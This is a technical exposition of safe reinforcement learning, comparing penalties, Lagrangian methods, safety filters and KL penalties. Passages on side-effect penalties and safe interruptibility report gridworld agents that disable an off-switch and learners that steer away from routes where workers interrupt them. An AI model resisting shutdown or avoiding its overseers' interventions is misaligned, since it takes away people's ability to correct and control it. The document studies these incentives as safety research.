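Many developers already use a version of the augmented Lagrangian method under the name PI control. PI control is a common way to damp the Lagrangian method, and it sets the weight using both the current violation and the accumulated past violations. The part of the weight proportional to the current violation affects the gradient in the same way as a quadratic penalty. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (2025) develops this equivalence.

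Augmented Lagrangian methods can still get stuck at infeasible stationary points. In the example with the dip, a run at x = 4 violates the limit by 0.5 in every round, so the multiplier λ grows without bound while x doesn't move. If a multiplier keeps rising while the violation stays the same, that suggests that training has reached such a point or that no setting of the model can meet the limit.

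## Why a penalty can enforce zero risk but not a small allowed risk

The usual safety penalty in reinforcement learning is simpler than a hinge. The designer subtracts a fixed number from the reward each time the agent fails, for example by crashing. A large enough penalty can make the best policy avoid failure completely, and that policy remains the best if the penalty is raised further. But if the designer is willing to accept a small risk, there may be no fixed penalty that produces a policy with that level of risk.

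A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of a reinforcement-learning problem. It consists of the states, the actions, the probability that each action leads to each next state, the rewards and the discount factor. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost for each step and a limit d on the total. The agent has to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where J_R(π) is the expected discounted sum of rewards under the policy π, and J_C(π) is the same sum for the costs.

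Suppose the cost function is 1 when the agent fails, which ends the run, and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, J_C is then the probability of failure. A limit of 0 means the agent must never fail, and a limit of 0.01 allows it to fail in one run out of a hundred. With discounting, a failure after t steps counts as γᵗ, so later failures count for less, but a limit of 0 still means the agent must never fail.

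### Never failing

To never fail, an agent must also avoid states from which failure is inevitable. A car travelling towards a wall at 100 km/h, ten metres away, hasn't crashed yet, but it can no longer brake in time. The viability kernel is the set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever. The car left the kernel when it came too close to the wall to stop.

In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) study the effect of subtracting a penalty p for failure. They assume that the environment is deterministic, that rewards are bounded, and that an agent outside the kernel fails within T steps, whatever it does. They prove that when p is above some finite threshold, no optimal policy that starts inside the kernel ever fails, and each earns as much task reward as any safe policy can.

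The proof compares leaving the kernel with staying inside. A policy that leaves will fail within T steps, so the penalty lowers the value of the state it enters by at least γᵀp. The reward it can gain by leaving is bounded, so a large enough p outweighs the gain. Every optimal policy therefore stays inside and never incurs the penalty, so its combined return equals its task return. It also has the highest task return of any safe policy, because a safe policy with a higher task return would have a higher combined return too.

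A larger penalty doesn't make the optimal policy more cautious, because it lowers only the returns of policies that fail, which were already worse. In the running problem, by contrast, raising the weight on c(x − 1) kept slowing the machine down. Massiani and colleagues still recommend a penalty not far above the threshold, because a very large one can hamper exploration and cause numerical problems.

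The proof requires a bound on the time to failure because discounting shrinks distant penalties. If an agent could leave the kernel and postpone failure arbitrarily long, it could make any fixed penalty negligible. In a deterministic environment with finitely many states, the bound always exists. An agent outside the kernel can't return to a state it has already visited, because it could then repeat the loop forever and never fail. In smooth physical models, there may be no such bound. For example, in an idealised model of a pencil standing on its tip, a smaller initial lean makes the fall take longer, with no upper limit. Massiani and colleagues note that such predictions often don't match reality.

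### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose an unsafe move earns an extra reward of 1 immediately and leads to failure T steps later. The penalty p outweighs this gain only if γᵀp is greater than 1, so p has to exceed γ⁻ᵀ.

| Steps until failure | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 1.11 | 2 |
| 5 | 1.05 | 1.69 | 32 |
| 20 | 1.22 | 8.2 | 1,048,576 |

The threshold in the theorem contains the same factor, multiplied by a bound on what the agent could gain by leaving the kernel. The penalty may therefore have to be very large to keep a short-sighted agent from causing a slow failure.

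Penalising an earlier event avoids much of this growth. In one of the examples that Massiani and colleagues solve exactly, a robot stands at the edge of a shelf. It loses 1 unit of reward per second until it reaches the far end, five seconds away, but gains 1 per second while falling. Rewards shrink by a factor of e, about 2.7, with each second of delay. The penalty for hitting the ground has to exceed 4.4 if the fall takes one second, and 295 if it takes five. A penalty at the moment the robot goes over the edge would only have to exceed 2, even for the longer fall.

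The threshold also depends on the task reward. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range, with a discount factor of 0.6. When the only reward was 1 for each step at the target point, any positive penalty was enough. When they instead gave 1 for being near the right height at any speed, the penalty had to be 111, because the satellite could collect reward on its way to failure. A reward function that subtracted reward for high speed and thruster use required a penalty of 136, because it made some safe states less attractive than unsafe ones.

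With no task reward, any positive penalty makes the best attainable value zero inside the kernel and negative outside. A safety filter that overrides unsafe actions can then use the learned values to locate the kernel.

Massiani and colleagues prove the theorem only for deterministic environments, but expect it to extend to random disturbances if the agent can stay safe whatever the disturbance. If every available policy carries some risk, as with driving on public roads, the designer cannot require zero risk and has to allow a small one. Whether the theorem holds for neural networks is an open question, because training that changes the value of an unsafe state can also change the values of safe ones. A network that chooses actions through a softmax gives every action some probability, so if any action leads to failure, the risk can approach zero but never reach it.

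### Failing rarely

Massiani and colleagues use a two-action example to show why the theorem doesn't extend to a nonzero limit. An agent chooses once between waiting, which earns nothing, and a risky action, which one step later earns a reward of 1 but causes failure. The discount factor is 0.1, and the discounted risk may be at most 0.01. If the agent takes the risky action with probability θ, its expected reward and its discounted risk are both 0.1θ. The best policy within the limit therefore takes the risky action with probability 0.1.

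Now replace the limit with a penalty p, which the agent receives one step after the failure. The combined objective is

0.1θ − 0.01pθ = 0.1θ(1 − 0.1p).

The best policy always takes the risky action when the penalty is below 10, because the bracket is positive, and never takes it when the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, the objective is zero for every θ, so the right policy scores no better than one that is certain to fail.

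The allowed risk doesn't appear in this formula. If the designer tightened the limit from 0.01 to 0.001, the right policy would take the risky action 1% of the time instead of 10%, but the penalty that produces the tie would still be 10.

The same problem can arise in any CMDP. The expected reward and expected cost are both linear in how often the policy takes each action in each state, so *ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) writes the CMDP as a linear programme. The attainable frequencies form a shape with flat sides, whose corners are deterministic policies. A fixed reward function, with or without a penalty, always has a maximum at a corner, and policies between corners can at best tie with it. The cost limit cuts through the shape, so the constrained optimum can lie between two corners, where the policy has to choose between actions at random.

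A CMDP typically can't be solved by finding the optimal Lagrange multipliers, using them to combine the costs with the task reward, and solving the resulting ordinary MDP. Moskovitz and colleagues call this shortcut the "scalarization fallacy". The exception is a limit close to the lowest or highest possible cost, where either the cost or the task reward dominates, which fits the theorem about never failing. Moskovitz and colleagues also found that earlier researchers had chosen extreme limits for one robotics benchmark to avoid unstable training, so good results there are weak evidence of how well a method handles intermediate limits.

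The two-action example is harder for a fixed penalty than many real tasks are. If a robot can choose among a hundred routes, each slightly faster and riskier than the one before, each route might be the best choice at some penalty. Some fixed penalty could then bring the robot's risk close to the limit, and randomising between two neighbouring routes would add little.

With a KL penalty, the combined objective has a single best policy, which is usually stochastic. Suppose the reference model takes the risky action half the time and the KL weight β is 0.01. The best policy then takes the risky action 50% of the time with a failure penalty of 10, 10% with a penalty of 12.2, and about 2% with a penalty of 14. The designer can reach the allowed risk, but only by finding the right penalty for that reference model and β.

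### Why a zero duality gap does not help

CMDPs have a property called strong duality, or a zero duality gap, which may seem to guarantee that the right fixed penalty solves the problem. In the example, put a weight λ on the discounted risk above the limit, so that the objective becomes

0.1θ − λ(0.1θ − 0.01).

The highest value that any θ can reach is 0.055 for λ = 0.5, 0.01 for λ = 1 and 0.02 for λ = 2. Over all λ, the lowest such maximum is 0.01, at λ = 1. The best policy within the limit also earns 0.01, so there is no gap.

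This equality applies only to the value of the objective, not to the policy that attains it. A weight of λ = 1 is equivalent to the penalty of 10, and at that weight every θ gives the same value, 0.01. As Massiani and colleagues explain, strong duality guarantees only that the constrained optimum is one of the best policies at the right weight. Other policies may tie with it, including some that break the limit or earn less than the limit allows.

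Lagrangian methods can still find the right policy because they don't keep the weight fixed. In this example, however, the best policy is never to take the risk when the weight is above 1, and always to take it when the weight is below 1. An agent that fully adapted to each new weight would keep switching between these two policies, even if its average rate of risk-taking over training approached 10%.

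Moskovitz and colleagues point out that the standard guarantees for these methods cover only that average, not the final policy. Averaging a neural network's parameters over training doesn't solve the problem, because the averaged network may not behave like an average of the earlier ones. Their method, ReLOAD, damps the swings by replacing each gradient, for both the policy and the weight, with twice the current gradient minus the previous one. They prove that the final policy converges to the constrained optimum in an idealised setting where the agent can adopt any policy and computes its gradients exactly.

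In another experiment, a simulated two-legged robot had to learn to walk while keeping its height below a limit. With a standard Lagrangian method, the average over several runs looked stable, but individual runs swung between walking upright and lying on the ground. With ReLOAD, the robot learned to walk on its knees.

To test the fallacy, Moskovitz and colleagues fixed the weight at an estimate of the optimal multiplier and compared this with ReLOAD on five robot tasks that make standard methods oscillate, with eight runs each. ReLOAD scored higher on all five, measured by task reward minus a weighted penalty for exceeding the limit. The result is consistent with the theory, but they took the estimate from the final weights of the oscillating runs, so an inaccurate weight may explain part of the difference.

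### A hinge on the total cost

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, appear to contradict all this. Their method, P3O, uses a fixed weight κ, and they prove that a finite weight gives the constrained optimum even when the limit is above zero. In simplified form, P3O maximises

J_R(π) − κ·max(0, J_C(π) − d).

The two results are compatible because the hinge acts on J_C, the expected cost over all runs. A penalty added to the reward at each step changes the objective by an amount that is linear in the action frequencies, so it cannot reproduce the hinge's kink at the limit.

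In the two-action example, the P3O objective is 0.1θ − κ·max(0, 0.1θ − 0.01). The table compares this objective, with κ = 2, to ordinary penalties for failure.

| Risky action taken | Penalty of 9 | Penalty of 10 | Penalty of 11 | Hinge with weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% of the time | 0.001 | 0 | −0.001 | 0.01 |
| 50% of the time | 0.005 | 0 | −0.005 | −0.03 |
| Always | 0.01 | 0 | −0.01 | −0.08 |

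With the hinge penalty, the objective has its maximum at 10% for every weight above 1. This follows from the threshold theorem for exact penalties, since the Lagrange multiplier here is 1. If the designer changes the limit, the kink and the best policy move with it.

Applying the hinge to each run separately would remove this effect. A run in which the agent fails has a discounted cost of 0.1, which is 0.09 above the limit, and a run in which it waits has no excess. The average excess is therefore 0.09θ, which is again linear in θ, so the best policy is again θ = 0 or θ = 1, except for a tie at one weight. The code therefore has to average the costs before applying the hinge.

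In training, the policy tends to cross the limit repeatedly, as gradient descent did with the hinge in the running problem.

P3O's guarantee has some gaps. Zhang and colleagues apply the guarantee even when the penalty weight equals the largest multiplier, but policies that break the limit can then score as well as the constrained optimum on the penalised objective. Their proof also assumes that the constrained optimum minimises the Lagrangian. This is true for an agent that can adopt any policy, but not always for a neural network's parameters, as the cosine example showed.

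The theorem also covers each policy update separately. It requires averages over the states that the new policy will visit, but the code has data only from the old policy. Zhang and colleagues show that the worst-case error from using the old data grows in proportion to the penalty weight κ. A weight far above the multiplier is therefore harmless in the theorem but can do damage in training.

In experiments, P3O ended close to the limit. On a task where a four-legged robot runs in a circle, with a cost limit of 50, P3O reached a reward of 254 at a cost of 46, averaged over five runs. PPO with a Lagrangian weight stayed further below the limit, with a reward of 190 at a cost of 28. On a task of gathering apples while avoiding bombs, with a cost limit of 0.5, P3O reached a reward of 4.57 at a cost of 0.51, and the Lagrangian version reached 3.49 at 0.48. P3O's excess of 0.01 over the limit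 is well within the margin of error.

### Overshoot and oscillation near the limit

Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025) argue in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that the hinge's abrupt change at the limit destabilises training. Their method, IP3O, replaces the flat part of the hinge with a smooth curve, so the agent earns a bonus for staying below the limit. The bonus grows as the cost falls, but levels off at a maximum α.

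Hazra and colleagues state that IP3O has the same solutions as the constrained problem whenever the weight is at least as large as the largest multiplier. This can't be right in general, because the bonus continues to reward lower costs after the agent has met the limit. IP3O is better understood as a penalty with a built-in safety margin. In the two-action example, with a weight of 2 and α = 0.01, the best policy takes the risky action about 3% of the time instead of 10%. With a weight of 20, the best policy never takes the risky action. Hazra and colleagues concede in their appendix that the term keeps pushing costs below the limit and so restricts the reward.

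The IP3O experiments used three sets of simulated robot tasks, with a cost limit of 25, a weight of 20 and 500 training epochs. On the running tasks, with α at 0.5, IP3O kept to the limit and earned more reward than most of the alternatives. Two methods earned more for two of the robots but had trouble meeting the limit. On a second set, with α at 1, IP3O had the fewest violations overall and gave up a little reward. On navigation tasks, with α at 0.1, it earned much more reward but often broke the limit. In a separate test on two of the running robots, reducing α to 0.1 also raised the reward and led to frequent violations. The designer therefore still has to tune α to trade reward for safety, even though the method contains an explicit limit.

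Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, instead try to shorten each violation. Their method keeps a Lagrangian weight and adds a quadratic penalty that acts only above the limit. It scales this penalty so that the correction is gentler where the cost responds more sharply to a change in the parameters, which reduces overshoot. The penalty and its gradient are zero at any policy within the limit, so the KKT points of the constrained problem stay the same.

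Belouadah and colleagues ran CSPO on nine tasks from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark, with five runs of 10 million steps each and a cost limit of 25. Over the last 100 of 500 epochs, CSPO's average cost was below the limit on all nine tasks, while several other methods exceeded it. On a task where a car has to reach buttons while avoiding hazards, CSPO ended at a cost of 23.4, PPO with a Lagrangian weight at 25.8, and a method with a logarithmic barrier at 34.7.

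Staying below the limit sometimes reduced CSPO's reward considerably. On the HalfCheetah running task, CSPO earned a reward of 2,008 with a cost of 15.5, while FOCOPS, an older method, earned 2,871 with a cost of 20.3, which was also within the limit.

Belouadah and colleagues also counted each method's violations and measured how many epochs it took to get back below the limit after one. The table compares CSPO with PPO-Lag, which is PPO with a plain Lagrangian weight, and APPO, which adds a quadratic penalty without CSPO's scaling.

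| Task | Epochs to recover: CSPO | PPO-Lag | APPO | Violations: CSPO | PPO-Lag | APPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 3.1 | 7.1 | 4.1 | 66 | 112 | 116 |
| PointButton | 3.7 | 5.1 | 5.2 | 104 | 83 | 145 |
| CarButton | 4.5 | 11.8 | 5.0 | 116 | 214 | 142 |
| Ant | 5.2 | 14.0 | 4.6 | 123 | 122 | 139 |
| HalfCheetah | 8.2 | 26.3 | 3.2 | 40 | 110 | 84 |

CSPO recovered faster than PPO-Lag on all nine tasks, but APPO was close behind CSPO on most of them and faster on three. Most of the improvement in recovery time seems to come from the quadratic penalty rather than the scaling. CSPO had fewer violations than APPO on every task. Belouadah and colleagues chose CSPO's correction strength separately for navigation and running tasks, but kept one set of settings for all tasks with each of the other methods. This may have favoured CSPO.

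## Side-effect penalties, interruption and corrected actions in reinforcement learning

A failure penalty or a cost limit needs a designer who can say what counts as failure. For a household robot that list would be very long, because almost anything it touches can break, spill or get stuck. A side-effect penalty avoids the list by charging the agent for changing its surroundings, whatever the change. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the combined reward as

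r(s, a) − β·d(s′; b),

where s′ is the state the agent reaches, b is a baseline state, d measures how far s′ departs from b, and β is the weight.

The right comparison here is the policy the designers would choose if they could write down everything they care about. An agent following it would walk around a vase on the way to a goal, but would break eggs to make an omelette. Since nobody can write this objective down for the real world, researchers test the penalties in small artificial worlds, where they measure harm with a score hidden from the agent.

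### Measuring the change

Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues introduced, compares the states the agent can still get to with those it could have got to from the baseline. In a deterministic world, let R(x; y) be γᴺ, where N is the smallest number of steps from x to y, or 0 if the agent can't get there at all. The penalty is the average loss over all states y:

d(s′; b) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(b; y) − R(s′; y), 0).

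Under relative reachability with γ at 1, an action that makes 40 of 100 states unreachable has a penalty of 0.4. A simpler measure depends only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline, so breaking one vase receives the same penalty as breaking a hundred. In a test on a grid of squares where a box blocked the way, any push was irreversible and so received the full penalty under the simpler measure. The agent with that measure therefore took the shortest path and wedged the box into a corner, while the agent with relative reachability pushed the box aside.

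Attainable utility preservation (AUP), from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaces the states with a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. In the version that Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, use, the combined reward is

R(s, a) − (λ/n) Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

where Qᵢ is the best return available for the i-th of n auxiliary rewards, and ∅ means doing nothing for one step. The reasoning is that wrecking a machine makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the one the designers failed to specify. In the 2019 gridworlds, five random auxiliary rewards were enough.

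### How the baseline creates new incentives

The obvious baseline is the agent's starting state. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a gridworld where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person. Once the person eats the sushi, the agent can't return to the starting state, so it avoids a penalty by taking the sushi off the belt. With this baseline, agents using relative reachability or attainable utility removed the sushi, while an agent with no penalty mostly left it alone. Choosing a smaller β wouldn't help, because the agent can reach its goal in the same number of steps either way, so any positive weight makes interfering the better option.

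A second baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. This avoids the sushi problem, but Krakovna and colleagues found a different problem in a world where a vase is moving along a belt and will break at the end. The agent gets a reward of 50 for taking the vase off. The vase is broken in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as a deviation on every later step. If the penalty is 1 for each such step and 15 steps remain, the agent loses 15 points by keeping the vase safe, but only a few by putting it back on the belt. The agent collected the reward and put the vase back.

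The stepwise baseline compares each action with doing nothing for that one step, so the agent is penalized for a change only once. It can miss delayed effects, because a vase that the agent has just put on a belt is still intact one step later. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with an off-switch that the agent can disable on either of its first two steps. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the agent stays on, and γ is 0.996. Disabling the switch now gives a discounted return of 250. Doing nothing gives 249, because the agent can still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty is therefore 1, whereas comparing with an actual shutdown would make it 250. The remedy is to simulate several steps of inaction after both acting and doing nothing, then compare the results.

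Turner and colleagues changed one design choice at a time across five gridworlds. The table shows whether each agent achieved the best outcome.

| Agent | Keeps crate out of corner | Avoids bumping into person | Leaves off-switch alone | Leaves rescued vase safe | Leaves moving pallet alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, stepwise baseline with simulation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
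| AUP, stepwise baseline without simulation | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AUP, never-acted baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AUP, penalising only decreases | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability, never-acted baseline | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The agent with no penalty passes the vase and pallet tests, so the penalties caused the failures there. The off-switch test shows why AUP penalises increases as well as decreases in what the agent can achieve. An agent that disables the switch can achieve more than it could after a shutdown, and a penalty on decreases alone ignores that gain. Penalising increases also discourages improvements the designers would welcome.

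Krakovna and colleagues report that agents penalized relative to the starting-state baseline left the off-switch alone, which seems to contradict the table. The penalty weights may explain the difference. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the best hidden score, whereas Turner and colleagues used λ = 0.67 and found that their starting-state agent left the switch alone only when λ exceeded 1.

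When λ is above 1, the agent fails in a different way, by never reaching the goal. The 2019 version of AUP scales the penalty so that ending the run incurs a penalty of exactly λ, because the agent can't earn any auxiliary reward afterwards. Reaching the goal ends the run, so the task reward of 1 falls to 1 − λ, which is 0.33 when λ is 0.67 but negative when λ is above 1. The agent without simulation avoids disabling the off-switch only when λ is above 1, so no single weight makes it succeed in all five worlds.

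Even the stepwise baseline relies on inaction being harmless. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. The car would crash if the agent stopped steering. Compared with that crash, spilling coffee in the car does no harm, so the agent isn't penalized for it.

### SafeLife

These gridworlds have dozens of states, and computing relative reachability exactly requires comparing every pair of states. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much larger test based on Conway's Game of Life and said that both penalties needed more research before they could work in such settings. In SafeLife, patterns of coloured cells grow and die by fixed rules while an agent builds or removes some of them for reward. Green cells don't affect the reward. The side-effect score measures how much the final green cells differ from those that would have developed without the agent.

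In 2020, Turner and colleagues scaled AUP to SafeLife with a single auxiliary reward. The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps, and an autoencoder (a network that learns to compress its input) learned to summarise each view as one number, which became the auxiliary reward. A second network learned the values for this reward over a million steps. The agent then trained on the combined reward for 3.9 million steps while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. The baseline was PPO trained on the task reward alone.

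| Task | Side effects relative to PPO | Task reward relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

A penalty can't raise the best attainable task reward, so the 111% means PPO alone had stopped short of the task optimum. Turner and colleagues suspect the penalty also acted as a kind of shaping that sped up learning. If so, the experiment doesn't measure how much the penalty would reduce a fully trained agent's task reward.

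They also tested a starting-state baseline, a plain penalty for every cell that differed from its initial state. It caused fewer side effects than AUP on two of the three tasks where nothing changes by itself. When new cells appeared at random, the agent trained with this penalty wandered about and usually earned nothing. Raising AUP's final λ to 0.5 made its agent more cautious, and raising it further made the agent stop moving. The tests mostly used the same eight worlds the agent had trained in, and side effects tended to increase as the number of worlds grew.

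### Learning as if nobody had interrupted

People sometimes need to take control of an agent while it is still learning, and this can change what it learns. Suppose a robot can deliver a package by a short route worth 10 or a long route worth 8. The short route goes through a crossing where, on half the runs, a worker overrides the robot and turns it back, ending the run with no reward, so the short route's average reward is 5. If the robot learns from that average, it will switch to the long route, where nobody interrupts it.

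In 2016 Orseau and Armstrong proposed a requirement called safe interruptibility that rules this out. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) restates it as the requirement that an agent that learns under interruptions must still arrive at a policy that would be optimal if the interruptions stopped for good. Here, that policy is to take the short route.

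Whether an algorithm meets the requirement depends on how it updates its values. After moving from s to s′ with reward r, Q-learning and Sarsa each move their estimate for the last action towards a target:

- Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′), using the best next action
- Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′), using the next action actually taken

At the crossing, driving on is worth 10 and turning back is worth 0. Without discounting, Q-learning's target for entering the crossing is 10 whether or not the worker steps in. Sarsa's target is 10 on some runs and 0 on others, so its estimate settles at 5 and the robot avoids the crossing.

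*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) notes that policy-gradient methods have the same weakness as Sarsa, and that a simple modification can sometimes fix it. For Sarsa, the code can compute the target using a next action sampled from the robot's own policy instead of the one the worker imposed. Once the robot has learned to drive on at the crossing, the target is 10 again. PPO and GRPO are policy-gradient methods, so they don't get Q-learning's protection automatically.

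Q-learning also depends on the code logging "turn back" as the action taken. If the code logs the robot's intended action, "drive on", together with the failed delivery, the value of driving on falls to 5 and Q-learning chooses the long route too.

Q-learning also has to keep trying every action in every state to find the best policy, and an interrupted robot can't try anything. Interruptions therefore can't happen every time, but their probability should approach 1 so that the agent ends up responding to them reliably. Both aims can be met if the probability rises slowly enough. Suppose that on the n-th visit to the crossing, the chance that nobody interrupts is 1/√n, and the chance that the robot explores is also 1/√n. Both happen with probability 1/n. The sum of 1/n over all visits is infinite, so the robot keeps getting chances to explore. If each chance were 1/n instead, the expected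 number of attempts would be only about 1.64, however long training lasted.

The guarantee covers a person overriding the agent's actions, but not a shutdown that ends the run as an event in the environment, because the agent then really does lose reward by leaving the switch alone. In Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, for example, an ordinary Q-learner with no side-effect penalty disabled the off-switch.

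### Filters that correct unsafe actions

A safety filter also overrides the agent, but it stays in place after training. The relevant comparison is therefore with the constrained optimum, the best policy among those that never take an unsafe action. A common filter replaces each unsafe action with the nearest safe one. If a machine's speed may not exceed 1 and the policy proposes 1.5, the machine runs at 1.

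Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, compare two ways to train with such a filter. The first treats the filter as part of the environment, so the learning algorithm receives only the proposed action and what followed. The second treats it as the last layer of the policy and computes gradients through it. They prove that the best attainable return is the same in both cases. For algorithms with stochastic policies that learn only the values of states, such as A2C, every parameter update is also the same. The results can differ for algorithms with deterministic policies, such as TD3.

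Both arrangements suffer from action aliasing, where the filter turns several proposed actions into the same safe one. Proposals of 1.5 and 3 both become a speed of 1, so they earn the same reward. In the running problem, where the task loss is (x − 2)², this does no harm because 1 is the constrained optimum. If the best speed for the task were 0.8 instead, a policy that starts at 1.5 would run the machine at 1, with a loss of 0.04. Small changes to the proposal would leave the speed at 1, so the slope would be zero and training would stop at a stationary point created by the filter, even though the optimum would still be the safe speed of 0.8.

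When the filter is part of the environment, this flat region appears in the critic, the network that estimates the value of each proposed action. In practice the critic learns the region imperfectly, and the remaining slopes can lead the policy out of it. When the filter is part of the policy, its derivative is exactly zero in the direction of the correction, so the policy gets no gradient in that direction. The experiments with TD3 fit this explanation. Average returns were higher with the filter in the environment than in the policy for balancing a quadrotor drone (−49 versus −66), navigation (−34 versus −51) and managing a building's energy use (−16 versus −26). The policy version did slightly better only on the pendulum, the simplest task.

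### A penalty for needing correction

The usual remedy is to subtract w times the squared distance between the proposed action and the executed one. In the example, this gives a proposal of 1.5 a gradient towards 1. Once the proposal is safe, the task reward moves it to 0.8.

Markgraf and colleagues observe that the penalty changes what training optimises. But if the agent can adopt any policy, no penalty weight changes the best executed behaviour. The best safe policy can propose safe actions in the first place, so it gets the highest return without incurring a penalty, just as a setting that minimises two losses also minimises their weighted sum.

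A policy that adds random noise to its proposals, as most do during training, loses this protection. If its average proposal is at the limit, about half its proposals exceed it, so a large w favours staying well inside the limit. Markgraf and colleagues' results for TD3 with the filter in the environment show how much the weight matters in practice. The figures are average returns, and higher is better.

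| Task | No penalty | w = 0.1 | w = 0.5 | w = 1 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −29.3 | −23.3 | −45.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −49.8 | −43.8 | −43.3 | −42.8 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −34.2 | −32.7 | −39.1 | −48.1 |
| Energy management | −16.1 | −18.7 | −20.0 | −23.1 | −20.9 |

Returns varied widely between runs, so the smaller differences mean little. In energy management, corrections fell from about 17 per run to none at the two highest weights while the return got worse, which is consistent with excessive caution. In navigation, corrections rose from 84 to 97 per run as the weight increased from 0 to 2. A policy that was optimal for the penalised reward would have needed fewer corrections, so a training failure is a more likely explanation there than excessive caution.

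When the filter is part of the policy, developers can add the squared distance directly to the policy's loss, but this pulls proposals only to the edge of the safe set. Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that predicts future penalties and can guide the policy further inside. With the better method and the best of four weights, the policy version reached −44 on the quadrotor, −26 on navigation and −13 on energy management. At least one of the two methods always matched or beat the penalised environment version, but training took roughly 3 to 12 times as long.

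### When a filter costs no return

An overcautious filter moves the optimum. If it caps the machine's speed at 0.8 when 1 is safe, the best loss in the running example is 1.44 instead of 1. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect filter, which blocks exactly the actions that could take the agent out of the viability kernel, does not worsen the optimum.

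The proof compares the actions available in each state. A perfect filter replaces unsafe proposals with safe actions and leaves safe proposals unchanged, so the agent can execute every safe action and no others. The best safe policy chooses from the same actions, so the filtered problem and the problem restricted to safe actions have the same Bellman equation and optimal values. A policy within ε of the best return in the filtered problem is therefore also within ε of the best safe return, provided that the same filter keeps running.

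The theorem assumes that every run starts inside the kernel, that rewards are bounded, and that the environment and the filter don't change during training. It also shows that an algorithm that converges in ordinary environments converges in the filtered one, but only if conditions such as sufficient exploration still hold there. It doesn't rule out the flat regions that action aliasing creates for a neural network.

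Oh and colleagues tested two learned filters on a simulated car from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark. In one task the car drives to a goal past pillars, and in the other it circles quickly inside a square wall. The first filter uses a network's estimate of whether the current state is safe. The second simulates up to 100 steps ahead and allows an action only if the car could come to a safe stop afterwards. Over five runs per task, the simulating filter had no violations. The estimating filter had some, but fewer than either of two methods without a filter. Final returns with both filters matched or exceeded those of the unfiltered methods, and on the circling task the simulating filter's return was clearly higher than all the others.

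The count of zero violations covers only the training of the driving policy, which took 100,000 steps for one task and 150,000 for the other. Learning the safety policy behind the filters took another two million steps in simulation. The good returns suggest that the filters were permissive enough on these tasks, but the experiments do not test the theorem's exact conditions because neither filter is provably perfect.

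### What a filter needs instead of a weight

Taking safety out of the objective can therefore avoid shifting the optimum, and it leaves no safety weight to tune. But the designer has to define failure in advance and know which actions lead to it, from a model of the environment or a good simulator. A safe set also has to exist, so a filter that demands zero risk won't work on public roads.

The filter also has to keep running after training, because the policy may not have learned to act safely without it. In Markgraf and colleagues' quadrotor task, the TD3 policy trained with the filter in the environment and no penalty still needed about 194 corrections per run. A penalty with w = 2 reduced this to 46.

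Filters are least useful for side effects, where the designer can't list the failures. A general rule, such as never making the starting state unreachable, would be easy to state, but Krakovna and colleagues point out that it would stop the agent from breaking eggs to make an omelette, however large the reward. A penalty would allow the omelette if the reward were large enough.

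## Penalties for moving away from a reference model

Side-effect penalties compare the world with a baseline because nobody can list every way to damage it. Developers of language models can't list every way text can be bad either, so they usually add a KL penalty, with weight β, for moving away from a reference model. The reference model is normally the model as it was before reinforcement learning.

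### The best policy under a KL penalty

The best policy has the closed form that DPO relies on. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it with a Lagrange multiplier. For a single prompt, the probabilities π(y) of the possible answers must sum to 1, and a multiplier λ enforces this. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

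r(y) − β(log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1) + λ = 0.

Solving for π(y) gives

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z collects everything that doesn't depend on y and makes the probabilities sum to 1. The best policy is therefore the reference model with each answer reweighted by exp(r/β). *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) adds that any other policy π falls short of the best value by exactly β·KL(π‖π\*).

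Suppose the reference model gives a bad answer, with reward 0, with probability 0.9 and a good answer, with reward 1, with probability 0.1. The task optimum is to always give the good answer. With the penalty, the good answer has probability 0.23 at β = 1, 0.45 at β = 0.5 and 0.9996 at β = 0.1. Its probability never reaches exactly 1, because the bad answer's weight stays at 0.9 for any finite reward on the good answer.

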